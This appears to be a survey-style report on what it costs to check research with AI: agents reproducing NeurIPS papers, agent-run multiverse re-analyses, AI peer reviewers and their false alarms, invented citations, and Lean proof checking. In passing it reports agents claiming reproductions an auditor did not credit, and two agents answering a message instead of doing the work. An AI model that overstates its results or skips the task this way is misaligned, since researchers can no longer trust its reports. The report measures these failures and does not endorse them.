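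In machine learning, checking a result can also mean training a model again. Salunkhe and colleagues collected 100 papers from NeurIPS 2025. For each paper, they fixed in advance one number to reproduce, the margin allowed and a compute budget of 8, 32 or 96 H100-hours (an H100-hour is one hour on one Nvidia H100 processor). The number came from the experiment that needed the least computation while still supporting the paper's main claim. Four agents, using DeepSeek-V4-Flash, Qwen3.6-27B, MiniMax-M2.7 and Muse Spark 1.2, each tried every paper once.

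| What the authors released | What the agent has to do | Papers | Reproduced by the best agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code, data and weights | Run or evaluate the released model | 34 | 41% |
| Code and data, no weights | Train the model, then evaluate it | 33 | 27% |
| Data, no code | Write the code, then run the experiment | 33 | 15% |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash did best in the first two groups and Muse Spark 1.2 in the third. Weighting DeepSeek-V4-Flash's three rates by how common each group is at the conference gives an overall rate of about 30 percent.

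Salunkhe and colleagues had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, trace each reported number to the command that produced it. Across 400 attempts, the agents claimed 128 successes and this auditor credited them with 73. MiniMax-M2.7 claimed 43 and was credited with 10, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash claimed 19 and was credited with 27. Human graders who scored the same runs without seeing the auditor's scores agreed with it fairly well, with an F1 of 0.82, where 1 is perfect agreement.

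The average run cost $12.21, with computing priced at $2 per H100-hour, and each confirmed reproduction cost $66. The other 327 attempts also cost money but gave little evidence of whether the papers were right. In 63 of them, the agent implemented the method but never checked any part of it against the paper's numbers. In another 76, the agent ran a faithful experiment but got a result outside the margin. No person repeated these experiments, so nobody knows whether the agent, the paper or ordinary variation between runs caused the mismatch. Salunkhe and colleagues mention a 2026 challenge to reproduce papers from another conference, ICML, in which the organizers re-verified every refutation an agent claimed.

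Salunkhe and colleagues also cite a human effort by Raff (2019), which reproduced 162 of 255 machine learning papers, or 64 percent, without using the authors' code. The two studies used different papers and standards of success, so the gap between 64 and 15 percent shows only roughly how far these agents lag behind people. Stronger agents would probably narrow it. Salunkhe and colleagues left out the Claude, GPT and Gemini models because of their cost, and none of the four studies tested GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1.

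### The compute floor

The agents in this benchmark rarely ran out of computing time. They used 1,888 of the 10,208 H100-hours available. On the 12 papers with the largest computing grants, they used about 6 percent of the hours granted, and one of 48 attempts succeeded. For experiments of this size, the checker's skill limits the check, and better agents could make it much cheaper.

Better agents cannot remove the computing cost of repeating larger experiments. A faithful retraining uses the same model, data and number of training steps as the original, so it needs about the same amount of computing. The original project usually cost more in total, because it included tuning and failed attempts that a checker can skip. The checker still has to pay for the final run, and that cost falls only when computing gets cheaper.

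For most of the 100 papers, this floor is low. At $2 per H100-hour, the smallest grant is worth $16 and the largest $192. But Salunkhe and colleagues picked the cheapest suitable experiment in each paper and left out any that needed more than 96 H100-hours. A hypothetical large run on 1,000 H100s for 30 days would use 720,000 H100-hours and cost $1.44 million. Repeating it with three different random seeds, to see how much the result varies by chance, would cost $4.3 million. Using an agent that does all the labor for a few dollars would barely reduce the total cost of such a check.

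Few groups outside the largest AI companies could afford this, and those that could have experiments of their own to run, so independent groups seldom repeat the largest training runs. A repeat also takes a month on the same hardware and needs data that the developer may not release. Checkers often can't tell beforehand what a repeat would cost. Salunkhe and colleagues could take the computing estimate directly from the paper in only 20 of their 100 cases.

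### Cheaper substitutes

Checkers who cannot repeat the whole experiment can do something smaller. Each substitute saves computing by leaving part of the claim untested.

| Substitute | Extra cost | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Testing the released weights | One evaluation of the finished model | Whether the described training produced the model; leaked test data |
| A smaller run | Whatever size the checker chooses | Effects that appear or disappear at full scale |
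| Repeating a random part | The share repeated, plus storage for saved copies | Rare faults; mistakes present in every part |
| Cryptographic proof | Little for the checker, many times the original computing for the producer | Bad data, wrong code and a badly designed experiment |

For large models, the usual choice is to test the released weights, often called a checkpoint. The checker runs the model on the test questions and compares its score with the paper's. This can cost a tiny fraction of what training cost, but it tests only whether this model gets this score. To check a claim that a new training method caused the improvement, the checker would also need a comparison model trained the old way. The check can also go wrong if the released settings don't match the paper. For seven of the 100 papers, Salunkhe and colleagues found that the released model's documentation or settings file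 gave a different setting from the paper.

A smaller run tests the method with a smaller model, less data or fewer steps. Salunkhe and colleagues did a version of this when they chose the supporting experiment that needed the fewest resources. Zhang and colleagues cut 500 iterations to 2, and their reproduced figure looked nearly identical to the original. That is good evidence that the code works but weaker evidence that the exact published values are right. A method that helps a small model may do nothing for a large one. If the small run fails, the authors can reply that the effect needs the full scale, and the checker would need far more resources to settle the argument.

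A checker can test a training run at full scale by repeating a random part of it. During training, the producer saves a copy of the model at regular intervals and publishes a digital fingerprint of each copy, so that any later change can be detected. The checker then picks some intervals at random, trains from the saved copy at the start of each one to its end, and compares the result with the next saved copy. Suppose a run has 1,000 intervals and the checker repeats 30, which takes 3 percent of the original computing. If the producer faked 100 of the intervals, the chance of catching at least one is about 1 − 0.9³⁰, or 96 percent, but if the producer faked only one, the chance is 3 percent.

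Repeating intervals of a training run can catch a producer who never did the training, or who did a large part of it differently. It does not catch an honest mistake that affects the whole experiment. If the training data contained the test questions, for example, every repeated interval would still match. Different hardware also gives slightly different results, so the checker has to allow some tolerance, and small manipulations within that tolerance can go undetected.

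The producer of a result can publish a cryptographic proof, a short mathematical certificate that a stated program, run on stated data, gave a stated output. Anyone can verify the proof much faster than they could run the program, and the data can stay secret. Making the proof takes far more computing than the original calculation, so the method has so far been impractical for training large models. It is more practical for small calculations, such as the final statistics in a paper, but readers can usually re-run those easily anyway, so the proof is most useful when the data are private.

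### When matching numbers are not enough

Repeating a computation exactly or proving it cryptographically does not show that the method was right, because a mistake in the method gives the same number every time. Testing whether the conclusion holds under other reasonable analyses or with new data requires separate checks.

In the corrected version of the benchmark that Zhang and colleagues used, the main findings of 30 of the 112 papers reproduced even though the code contained minor errors or inconsistencies. In the original version, the agents gave the correct score to only 14 percent of the papers in this category, and they rated many of the others as either irreproducible or perfect. Someone who needs to know whether the code does what the paper describes must still read the code.

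Yue and colleagues used software to check a paper describing a system that generates 3D city scenes from written instructions. The software extracted 116 claims from the paper and planned seven experiments. Only one ran at first, and three ran after repairs. In one of these three, the software gave the same scene two different instructions, "university campus" and "industrial district", and kept the random seed fixed. The program produced images both times, but the descriptions it passed to the drawing stage were identical. Inspection of the code had already shown that the program picked from a list of prepared descriptions. The image-quality score, where lower is better, was about 391, compared with 369 in the paper, and the software could not find the reason for the difference. A checker who compared only the scores would have seen a modest discrepancy and learned nothing about whether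 the instructions had any effect.

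## Re-analysing the data in other defensible ways

Code that reproduces a paper's numbers exactly also repeats every choice the authors made, including which observations to include, how to measure the outcome, what to control for and which statistical model to use. Several options are often reasonable for each choice, and the conclusion may hold under only one of them.

Suppose a new law had no effect on company investment, and there are 20 reasonable ways to analyze the data. Each has a 5 percent chance of giving a statistically significant effect, meaning one that chance alone would rarely produce. If the 20 analyses were independent, the chance that at least one gave a significant effect would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64 percent. Analyses of the same data overlap, so the real figure is lower, but still well above 5 percent. Re-running the code will reproduce a significant result whether the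 researcher tried several analyses and reported that one or happened to choose it first.

A robustness analysis tests how much a result depends on the choices made in analysing the data. The checker lists the choices and the defensible options for each, runs the combinations and reports how far the estimates spread. Researchers call the full version a multiverse analysis and each combination a specification. Six choices with three options each give 729 specifications, so checkers usually vary only the choices likely to matter most. They then report the share of specifications that estimate an effect in the published direction, the share that are also statistically significant, and how much each choice changes those shares.

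### What it costs people

Researchers have mostly re-analysed data by giving the same dataset to many analysts. In one such project, 164 finance teams with 343 researchers tested six hypotheses about stock trading. They spent about 27 person-years on it, according to *When AI Analysts Disagree* (Gao and Xiao, 2026). At 1,800 working hours a year, that is about 300 hours per team, or $4.9 million in total at $100 an hour. The variation in estimates between teams was about as large as the statistical uncertainty within a single team's analysis.

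*Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) examined more claims, with less work on each. For each of 100 published studies, at least five analysts independently re-analyzed one claim, and 34 percent of the re-analyses gave the same result as the original within a set tolerance. The 504 re-analyses took 457 analysts, according to the Max Planck Institute's *Felix Rusche contributed as an analyst to a large-scale international replication study*. *Nature* published the results 14 months after receiving the manuscript.

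The project that reproduced 110 social science papers, mentioned earlier, also tested their robustness. *Reproducibility and robustness of economics and political science research* (Brodeur, Mikola and colleagues, 2026) reports that 72 percent of the originally significant estimates stayed significant in the same direction. More experienced teams found lower robustness, so the result depends partly on who does the checking. The teams spent an average of 13 active days on each article, according to *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research* (Gao and Xiao, 2026). If an active day is eight hours of one person's work, that is 104 hours, or $10,400, per article, compared with the 25 hours that one working day per researcher would imply.

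### Many AI analysts on one dataset

Gao and Xiao, finance and management researchers at the University of Texas at Dallas, first tried replacing the human teams with AI agents. They gave 150 Claude agents the same ten years of trading records for one US stock fund and six hypotheses modeled on those the 164 teams had tested. The experiment cost $1,558 and took about 25 hours.

The agents also disagreed about how trading volume had changed. Those that measured it in dollars found growth of about 6.1 percent a year, and those that counted shares found a fall of about 4.6 percent a year. All 150 estimates were statistically significant. The spread of estimates barely changed when agents reviewed each other's reports. When they saw the five top-rated reports, many copied them, and some switched methods for no analytical reason. Of the agents that had used dollars, 87 percent switched to shares,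 while 68 percent of those that had used shares switched to dollars.

The agents also tried fewer approaches than the human teams. All 150 fitted a straight trend line, and none used the relative-change method that 58 percent of the human teams chose. The wording of the instructions may explain part of this. Still, the agents' analyses, which cost $1,558, were less varied than those from 27 person-years of human work, and much of the money was spent on repeating the same few approaches.

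### Ten published papers for $28 to $96 each

Gao and Xiao therefore changed the design. One agent now lists the options once, and others judge, run and check them. They applied this to ten papers from a leading management journal, all with data and enough code or documentation to reproduce the main estimate. The work on each paper goes through these steps:

1. An agent records the paper's main claim, and a person reviews that record.
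2. A second agent reproduces the main estimate, a step whose difficulty depends heavily on what the authors released.
3. A third lists the choices a competent researcher would face, with every plausible option. It produced 138 to 266 options per paper.
4. A fourth rates each option as valid, questionable or invalid under written rules. It picks the four to eight choices that matter most and fixes the test of significance before anyone has seen an alternative estimate.
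5. A fifth writes and runs the code for the 100 to 250 specifications that normally result, and a sixth reviews that code. Serious errors go back for repair.
6. The last two look up what the authors said about the decisive choices and write the report.

Re-analysing the median paper cost $56 and took 3.2 hours of agent time, with times ranging from 2.0 to 4.9 hours. The ten papers cost $553 in total and produced 1,755 estimates, or about 32 cents per estimate. These figures exclude the hours researchers spent choosing the papers, reviewing the records and checking the final reports.

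The effect was usually in the published direction, but it was often not statistically significant. The table shows six of the ten papers, which Gao and Xiao keep anonymous. A specification counts as significant if its effect is in the published direction and its p-value is below 0.05, the usual threshold.

| Paper | Specifications | Published direction | Also significant | Reading by Gao and Xiao |
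|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 216 | 100% | 30% | The effect holds but is about half the published size |
| C | 176 | 95% | 3% | The direction holds; the published test overstated the certainty |
| E | 108 | 22% | 0% | The published estimate comes from comparisons with units already treated |
| F (main result) | 96 | 100% | 67% | The main result holds |
| H | 180 | 77% | 0% | No specification passes a test based on the study's random assignment |
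| J | 192 | 93% | 47% | Nearly all the significant specifications show an "effect" before the treatment began |

In Paper C, the treatment applied to whole areas, but the published test counted smaller groups as separate pieces of evidence. When the agents tested at the level of the areas, the p-value of the published specification rose from below 0.001 to 0.15. In Paper A, 58 percent of specifications were significant under the published definition of the outcome and 2 percent under an alternative definition. Five of the ten papers stated that a particular choice or diagnostic was harmless, or published a reassuring check, but their own data did not support this.

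The ten papers provide little evidence about how often published results are fragile. Gao and Xiao chose three while building the system, two papers for their subject, and five at random from one year.

The reviewing agents recorded five errors in the other agents' work that would have made results untrustworthy, and about 40 other major ones. One agent labeled an invalid procedure as a randomization test. Another built a placebo test, which looks for an effect where none should exist, in such a way that the real effect could influence the result. Both errors would have produced plausible numbers. The reviewers caught them before any person looked, but nobody knows how many errors they missed, and Gao and Xiao say that ten papers are too few to estimate a false-alarm rate.

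### 324 finance papers

The larger study by Gao and Xiao covers 324 papers that reuse 13 natural experiments, which are events or rule changes that affect some firms and not others for reasons outside the researchers' control. In one, the US securities regulator lifted certain limits on short selling (betting that a share price will fall) for every third stock in a large index. Dozens of papers have used this trial to study different outcomes.

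The steps are similar, but the agents found the authors' data or code for only 20 papers, so they usually had to rebuild the dataset from commercial and public databases. Agents that built or reviewed the data could not estimate the effect, which kept them from adjusting the data to match the published result.

The median paper took about 88 agents, of which about 66 only ran scripts and routine commands. In ten sampled runs, the median time from first agent to last was 22 hours, including waiting. Median token use was 126 million, including text the models re-read from storage, which would cost $126 at an assumed average of $1 per million tokens. At 13 active days per article, human teams would need about 4,200 days for the whole set.

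The agents reproduced the main estimate for 42 percent of the papers that reported an effect. They succeeded for 15 of the 18 papers with authors' materials and for 39 percent of the rest. On average, 68 percent of a paper's specifications found an effect in the published direction, but only 25 percent were also significant, even at a looser threshold of 0.10. For 23 percent of the claims, no specification was both significant and in the published direction.

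That 25 percent does not mean that three-quarters of the findings are wrong. It includes papers whose original result the agents never reproduced, often because their rebuilt sample differed from the original. The average share was 41 percent where they reproduced the main estimate and 14 percent where they did not. A true effect can also lose significance under analysis choices that add noise. The 25 percent is also not directly comparable with the 72 percent in Brodeur and colleagues' project, which drew on journals that require authors to share data and code.

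Changing several choices at once is a stricter test than the usual robustness table, which changes one at a time. For reproduced claims, the original specification passed the agents' significance test 81 percent of the time. The share fell to 64 percent with one choice changed and 47 percent with three or more. In 50 of the 306 papers that claimed an effect, a single choice decided the result, meaning that the claim held in at least half the specifications under one option and at most a tenth under another. In one paper on a state law, the claim held in 100, 81 or 2 percent of specifications, depending on which of three accepted estimation methods the agents used.

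More errors remained at the end of this study. The first code review found errors that made the estimates unreliable in 49 papers, and the agents fixed all of these. But 108 lesser findings were still unresolved in 69 papers, 14 of which could change estimates. In 115 papers, the rebuilt sample still broke a documented rule in a way the reviewers thought could be fixed. In two cases, agents replied to a message from the researchers instead of doing the work, and the researchers discarded the output.

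Gao and Xiao also had to restart interrupted stages in 91 runs and settle a few questions that the agents could not, such as which estimate in a paper was the main one. They ran the system once on each paper, with a single agent rating the options, so they do not know how much a second run's results would differ.

### Deciding which choices are defensible

The ten-paper study does offer a second opinion. Gao and Xiao had another developer's model, GPT-5.6 Sol, repeat the whole process. Its ratings agreed with the original ones on 221 of 334 matched options, and its overall verdict agreed on six of the ten papers. The disagreements were large:

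| Paper | Significant specifications, Claude agents | Significant specifications, GPT-5.6 Sol | Source of the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30% | 0% | Test of significance |
| D (first outcome) | 78% | 0% | Test of significance |
| H | 0% | 38% | Test of significance |
| I | 10% | 46% | GPT-5.6 Sol never proposed controlling for a trend |

A third model, GPT-6 Astra, then judged the options for papers A, D and H. It chose GPT-5.6 Sol's option for H and none of the available tests for A and D. More computing would not settle this, because the models disagree about which method suits the study. That decision needs someone who knows how the treatment was assigned and what statisticians accept for that design.

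The ratings matter less for averages over many papers than for a journal's decision on one paper. In the finance study, the rating agent excluded at least one of the authors' own options in 259 of the 324 papers. When another agent put these options back, the average share of supporting specifications rose only from 23 to 26 percent.

A wide spread may mean that the evidence is weak, that the sample is too small to detect a real effect reliably, or that the options answer different questions. For example, the dollar value of trades can rise while the number of shares traded falls, so the authors need to say which one they mean by trading volume. The agents try to remove options that change the question, but this requires a judgment about what the paper claims.

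A narrow spread can be falsely reassuring, because an option that every agent overlooks is never counted. In the cases Gao and Xiao observed, a missing option made a paper look more robust than it was. Paper J's 47 percent looked respectable until the placebo test. Every specification also uses the same data, so none of them reveals a mistake in data collection.

### More results to read

Before agents, few papers got a multiverse analysis, so few people had to read one. In the finance study, an agent picked the four to six analysis choices in each paper that most threatened its claim, 1,855 in all. It found no comment by the authors on 42 percent of them, so a reader would often have to work out the justification alone. For another 18 percent, the authors had made a testable statement about the choice, and the agent's re-run did not support it. Each of these mismatches could come from an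 error by the authors or from the rebuilt data.

If an expert needs 20 minutes to judge one such choice, the 1,855 would take about 620 hours, or nearly two hours per paper. At $100 an hour, that is about $190 per paper, more than three times the median $56 cost of running the analysis in the ten-paper study. An expert who didn't trust the agents' selection and checked all 69,189 option ratings, at 30 seconds each, would need another 580 hours.

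The authors would have to spend time too. Gao and Xiao recommend that authors be able to inspect and dispute an assessment before anyone publishes it under their names. Authors can also run the same tools before submission. Gao and Xiao warn that if referees expect every result to survive every check, authors may report only the checks that pass.

An editor could reduce referees' reading by sending them only the choices that change the conclusion. In the finance study, a single choice decided the result in 50 papers, and judging one such choice in each would take about 17 hours in total. This approach would leave out papers where several choices each matter a little and papers where no specification supported the claim.

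## Reviewing a paper by reading it

Nearly all papers in journals and major conferences are reviewed, whereas few have their code re-run and fewer still get a hundred alternative analyses. In a review, a few experts read the manuscript, judge whether the work is sound, new and important, and each write a report advising an editor whether to accept it.

### A few hours per paper

*A billion-dollar donation* (Aczel, Szaszi and Holcombe, 2021) assumes that a review takes about six hours, based on what reviewers report. It estimates that reviewers worldwide spent more than 100 million hours on peer review in 2020, and that the time US reviewers spent was worth more than $1.5 billion. Today's total could be higher, because reviewers have more papers to read, or lower, because they can hand some of the work to AI. *Can AI Help Fix Peer Review Instead of Breaking It?* (Verma, 2026) cites a survey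 in which more than half of researchers said they had used AI tools while reviewing.

Six hours is enough for a careful reading and a report, but not much else. Checking 50 references at one minute each would take 50 minutes, and a serious audit of the code could take all six hours. Reviewers therefore usually take the data, the code and the reported numbers on trust. *PaperDoctor* (Lin, Hu and colleagues, 2026), which describes an AI system that checks drafts for their authors, notes that reviewers rarely open a paper's code, so they almost never notice when it differs from the paper's description.

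Reviewers also miss many errors that are visible in the text. For *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* (2008), Schroter and colleagues put nine major errors into each of three papers and sent the papers to reviewers for the *BMJ*, a medical journal. On the first paper, the reviewers found an average of 2.6 of the nine errors, or 29 percent.

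### More papers to review

NeurIPS received 9,467 submissions in 2020 and 21,575 in 2025. If each paper gets three six-hour reviews, total reviewing time grew from about 170,000 hours to about 388,000. The 2025 total is about 216 years of full-time work for one person.

NeurIPS has twice measured how consistent its decisions are. In 2014, the organizers gave 166 submissions to two independent committees, which disagreed on 43 of them, or 26 percent. Each committee accepted about 22.5 percent of its papers, and two committees choosing at random at that rate would have disagreed on about 35 percent. When the organizers repeated the experiment in 2021 with 882 papers, the committees disagreed on 23 percent. With that much disagreement, about half of the accepted papers would change if the conference reviewed its submissions again.

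Submissions grew more than fivefold between the two experiments, but decisions were not noticeably less consistent in 2021. Committees also judge novelty and importance, so their disagreements do not measure how many errors the reviewers missed. Still, authors and readers cannot treat acceptance as a precise measurement, and adding a second committee doubles the reviewing work.

*More Versus Better* (Gartenberg, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) is a study by the management journal *Organization Science* of how AI has affected its own reviewing. It covers 6,957 first submissions and 10,389 reviews from January 2021 to February 2026. The editors used a detection program, Pangram, to estimate how much of each text AI had written. They report only overall trends because such programs can be wrong about a single text. Submissions rose 42 percent after the release of ChatGPT, and manuscripts with AI-written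 text account for nearly all of the increase.

After ChatGPT's release, the journal received 473 submissions whose abstracts scored as mostly AI-written. Editors rejected 70 percent of them without sending them to reviewers and invited revisions of 15, about one in 32. They invited revisions of about one in eight manuscripts with little or no AI text. When Gartenberg and colleagues compared manuscripts by the same authors, however, AI use no longer predicted the decision, so the gap may partly reflect which authors rely most on AI.

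To handle the extra volume, the journal increased the number of deputy editors from six to eleven and of active senior editors from about 30 to 60. Some deputy editors now handle more than 250 manuscripts a year. If they spend half an hour on each, that is more than 125 hours of volunteer work, much of it on papers that no reviewer will see.

By early 2026, more than 30 percent of the reviews also showed some use of AI. AI-written reviews contained more about theory and less about data than other reviews of the same manuscript, so they were less useful for checking the evidence. Gartenberg and colleagues found little sign that these reviews affected decisions and think editors were probably ignoring them.

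### Reviews for less than a dollar

Some conferences now generate AI reviews themselves. AAAI, a large AI conference, received more than 30,000 submissions for 2026, about twice as many as the year before. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that the conference needed a committee of more than 28,000 people, nearly three times the previous size. Each of the 22,977 papers that entered full review got one clearly labeled AI review and at least two human ones.

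The system made five passes over each paper, covering the argument, the presentation, the experiments, the technical correctness and the significance. It could run Python code to check calculations and search the web for related work. It then drafted a review, criticized the draft and revised it. The reviews contained no score or recommendation. The system finished all the reviews in less than a day for under $1 per paper, which OpenAI covered by donating credits.

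The AI reviews therefore cost less than $23,000 in total. If the two human reviews took six hours each at $100 an hour, they cost $1,200 per paper, or $27.6 million for the conference. The AI reviews did not replace any human reviewers, so they did not reduce this cost.

Authors and committee members submitted 5,834 responses to a voluntary survey. On a scale from −2 to 2, they rated AI reviews 0.67 points above human ones for identifying technical errors. They also thought AI reviews were more likely to dwell on minor issues and somewhat more likely to contain errors. Among committee members, 47 percent said the AI found a problem that a human would have struggled to catch, and 49 percent said it overlooked something a human would probably have caught. Only 14 percent said it changed their view of the paper. These results are opinions, and nobody checked whether each criticism was correct.

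AI models are much less useful for deciding whether to accept a paper. Verma and his colleagues asked six OpenAI models to review 137 papers from a 2017 computational linguistics conference, using the conference's reviewer guidelines. Four of the models accepted nearly all of the papers, and the other two, o3 and GPT-5, accepted about two-thirds. The conference had accepted less than a quarter of its submissions. Newer models may be stricter, but a list of specific errors is more useful to an editor than a favorable score, because someone can check the errors. Ananya (2026) reported in *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* that AI reviewers can also be deceived.

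### How many errors AI reviewers find

Researchers measure the recall of AI reviewers by giving them papers with known errors. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* (2025) used real errors, including duplicated figures and mistakes in proofs. In most other tests, researchers plant errors in published papers or preprints, so they can easily create many of them. *FLAWS* (2025) did this with papers from ICML, a machine learning conference, and gave each AI model up to ten guesses per paper. *ProReviewer* (2026) tested AI reviewers on 115 papers from another team's dataset, each with one planted logical error.

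Two newer studies cover a wider range of reviewers. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and tested general AI models and two commercial review services. Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, planted 357 errors in 30 recent preprints and tested twelve reviewers.

| Study | Errors | Share found |
|---|---|---|
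| *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* | 91 real errors in 83 papers | 21% by the best model |
| *FLAWS* | 713 planted, machine learning | About 39% by the best model |
| *ProReviewer* | 115 planted, findings and conclusions | 15% to 21% with general models, 27% with the best system |
| Biswas and colleagues | 783 planted, AI conference papers | 43% with a single prompt, 64% with the AAAI system |
| Litvak | 100 planted, psychology | 30% to 71%, depending on the reviewer |
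| Zubeldia and colleagues | 177 planted, astrophysics; 180 planted, machine learning | Up to 71% in astrophysics and 81% in machine learning |

The newest models do much better than those of 2025, but the rows are not directly comparable because the errors differ in difficulty. *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (2026) reports that one call to a current model would catch more than half of 29 errors in equations and proofs, taken from the same collection of real errors. The earlier 21 percent covered all 91 errors in the collection, many of them in figures, so the improvement is probably smaller than the two numbers suggest.

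The choice of model matters most. Zubeldia and colleagues used the same one-sentence prompt to ask three models for a referee report. On the astrophysics papers, GPT-5.5 found 61 percent of the errors, Claude Opus 4.7 37 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro 12 percent. A small model trained on about 79,000 conference reviews found less than 3 percent, so that training did not make it good at finding errors.

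Tools help when a model needs to calculate or look something up. Claude Opus 4.7 found 79 percent of the numerical errors in the astrophysics papers when it only read them. Given the same instructions, it found 91 percent when it could also write and run Python code.

AI reviewers are weakest at noticing what is missing. In Litvak's test, the seven errors that no system caught were all deletions. In one of these cases, Litvak had removed the details of the study's pre-registration (a public plan filed before the study) and the statement that the authors had reported every measure and exclusion. Without these, a reader cannot rule out that the authors tried many analyses and reported the best one. A careful reviewer would ask about the missing information.

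The most expensive system did not find the most errors. In Litvak's test, GPT-5.5 cost about 30 cents per paper and found 71 errors. Refine, a commercial service that economics societies are adding to their journals' submission process, cost about $50 per paper and found 57, including some that the other systems missed. Gemini 3 Flash cost less than half a cent per paper and found 36.

These recall figures are well above the 29 percent for the *BMJ* reviewers, but the papers and errors were different. Litvak, like Zubeldia and colleagues, also relied on AI models to decide whether a review had identified a planted error, with only limited human checking. Litvak adds that nobody knows how closely planted errors resemble the ones authors make. If omissions are more common among real errors than among planted ones, these tests make AI reviewers look better than they are.

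### The cost of false alarms

An AI reviewer can raise its recall by complaining about everything, so its false alarms matter as much as the errors it finds. False alarms are harder to measure, because an expert has to judge each complaint. In the 2025 test on real errors, only about 6 percent of the best model's complaints matched a known error. The share of correct complaints may be higher, because the list of known errors may be incomplete.

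Zubeldia and colleagues ran their reviewers on unaltered papers and checked the clear-cut complaints with AI models and software. Most systems had false-positive rates below 10 percent, and complaints about mathematics were the main source of false alarms. Lin and colleagues instead asked researchers to judge 1,299 complaints from their system about 30 unfinished papers the researchers had written. The researchers accepted 71 percent as real problems and were unsure about or rejected the rest. Some of the complaints were about writing and layout, where an author can easily see whether the complaint is right.

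Lin and colleagues' system raised about 43 complaints per paper. If each took three minutes to check, an author would need more than two hours for all of them, which would cost about $217 at $100 an hour.

An editor screening for serious errors faces a similar problem. In an invented example, a journal runs an AI reviewer on 1,000 papers for 30 cents each, and 100 of the papers contain one serious error. The reviewer finds 70 of these errors and raises an average of one false alarm per paper. An expert needs 30 minutes to check each reported error.

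| | Complaints to check | Expert hours | Cost per real error found |
|---|---|---|---|
| The example as described | 1,070 | 535 | $769 |
| The AI reviewer is free | 1,070 | 535 | $764 |
| It finds 90 errors instead of 70 | 1,090 | 545 | $609 |
| It raises 200 false alarms instead of 1,000 | 270 | 135 | $197 |

The AI reviewer accounts for only $300 of the $53,800 total in the first row, so making it free would save almost nothing. Raising its recall helps, but reducing its false alarms helps far more, so choosing a reviewer by price or recall alone can be a mistake. Even in the first row, the screen takes 535 hours, compared with 6,000 hours for one human review of every paper. But it misses 30 of the serious errors and doesn't check whether the papers are new or important.

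In Litvak's test, AI reviewers that found more errors also tended to write more comments. But GPT-5.5 wrote fewer comments and found more errors when it used extra reasoning. It wrote 512 comments on the ten papers and found 71 planted errors, compared with 704 comments and 66 errors without extra reasoning. Litvak did not measure how many of the comments were wrong.

### Adding more AI reviewers

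One way to filter out false alarms is to have several AI models review the paper and keep only the complaints they agree on. This works well if the models make different mistakes, but if they make the same ones, their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent reviewers.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested this with nine models from seven developers. The models judged how two short texts were related, for example whether one followed from the other. Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people on each item, and estimated how many independent judges the panel was worth:

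effective judges = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err together. With nine judges and a correlation of 0.391, the formula gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18 effective judges. Adding more models with the same correlation could not raise the panel above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6 effective judges.

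The panel's majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, compared with 71.8 percent for the best single model. When all nine models agreed, they were wrong about 9 percent of the time, but nine independent judges of similar accuracy would almost never be unanimously wrong. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) similarly reports that ten openly available models were worth about 3.5 independent judges. Both studies used short judgment tasks, so the exact numbers may not carry over to whole papers.

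Litvak's results seem to conflict with Kohli's. The best system found 71 of the 100 planted errors, the general AI models together found 91, and all the systems together found 93. Litvak counted an error as found if any one system caught it, whereas Kohli counted votes, so in Litvak's count even models with strongly correlated errors can raise the total by finding a few different things. Running the same model three times did not find more errors, so the gain came from using different models.

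Combining the findings of every model also combines their false alarms. The systems in Litvak's test wrote 3,641 comments in total, about 364 per paper before removing duplicates. Together they found 22 more errors than the best single system but wrote 3,129 more comments, or 142 per additional error. An editor could avoid many of these comments by choosing two or three models that differ, since most of the gain came from the first few additions.

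Adding a human reviewer to an AI review may help more than adding another AI model. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (2026) found that human and AI reviewers mostly objected to different paragraphs of the same papers. This doesn't show which objections were correct, but it is consistent with the AAAI survey, where committee members thought each kind of reviewer caught things the other missed.

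### Invented citations

Language models sometimes cite papers that do not exist. A reader can easily check for this by searching for the title, but reviewers still miss it. In January 2026, GPTZero, which sells AI-detection software, reported that it had scanned 4,841 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025 and confirmed about 100 invented citations in roughly 50 of them, though several reviewers had read each of those papers.

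Reviewers have little reason to check references, because only about one accepted paper in 97 was affected. At 50 references per paper and one minute per reference, a reviewer would spend about 81 hours for each affected paper found. A reviewer with six hours per paper will usually find more serious problems by reading the methods.

Lin and colleagues' software runs up to three web searches for each reference and reports the references that have no match. If a search costs one cent, checking 50 references costs at most $1.50 per paper, or about $7,300 for all 4,841 papers. That is about $145 per affected paper. Someone still has to look at the references the software could not find, because a citation may misspell a real paper's title or the paper may not be online.

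An invented citation shows that the authors did not check that part of the text, which is a reason to look more closely at the rest. It does not prove that the paper's results are wrong, as the NeurIPS organizers pointed out.

It is much harder to tell whether a real paper supports the sentence that cites it. Zubeldia and colleagues planted citations that misrepresent the cited paper, for example by reversing its finding. On the astrophysics papers, their own system, which retrieved and read the cited papers, found 47 percent of these errors. No other system found more than 27 percent.

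## Checking mathematical proofs by machine

Anyone who checks a proof by reading it can miss a step that is persuasive but wrong. Mathematicians can avoid this by writing the proof in a language that a program checks line by line. In 2026, AI systems began to write such proofs for research results. For a few famous problems, checking the answer now takes far less effort than finding it.

To check a proof by machine, someone has to translate it into a formal language, run the checker, and confirm that the statement the machine checked matches the paper's claim. AI has greatly reduced the work of translation, and running the checker takes only computing time. Confirming the match still depends on people who know the subject.

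### How Lean checks a proof

The results below all use Lean, a programming language for writing proofs. To show that the sum of two even numbers is even, a Lean proof first needs a definition, for example that a whole number n is even if n = 2k for some whole number k. Given two even numbers, 2j and 2k, the proof must name the whole number that is half their sum, j + k, and show that 2j + 2k = 2(j + k). Lean rejects a proof with gaps, though it can fill in many routine steps, and a proof can use any theorem in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of checked mathematics.

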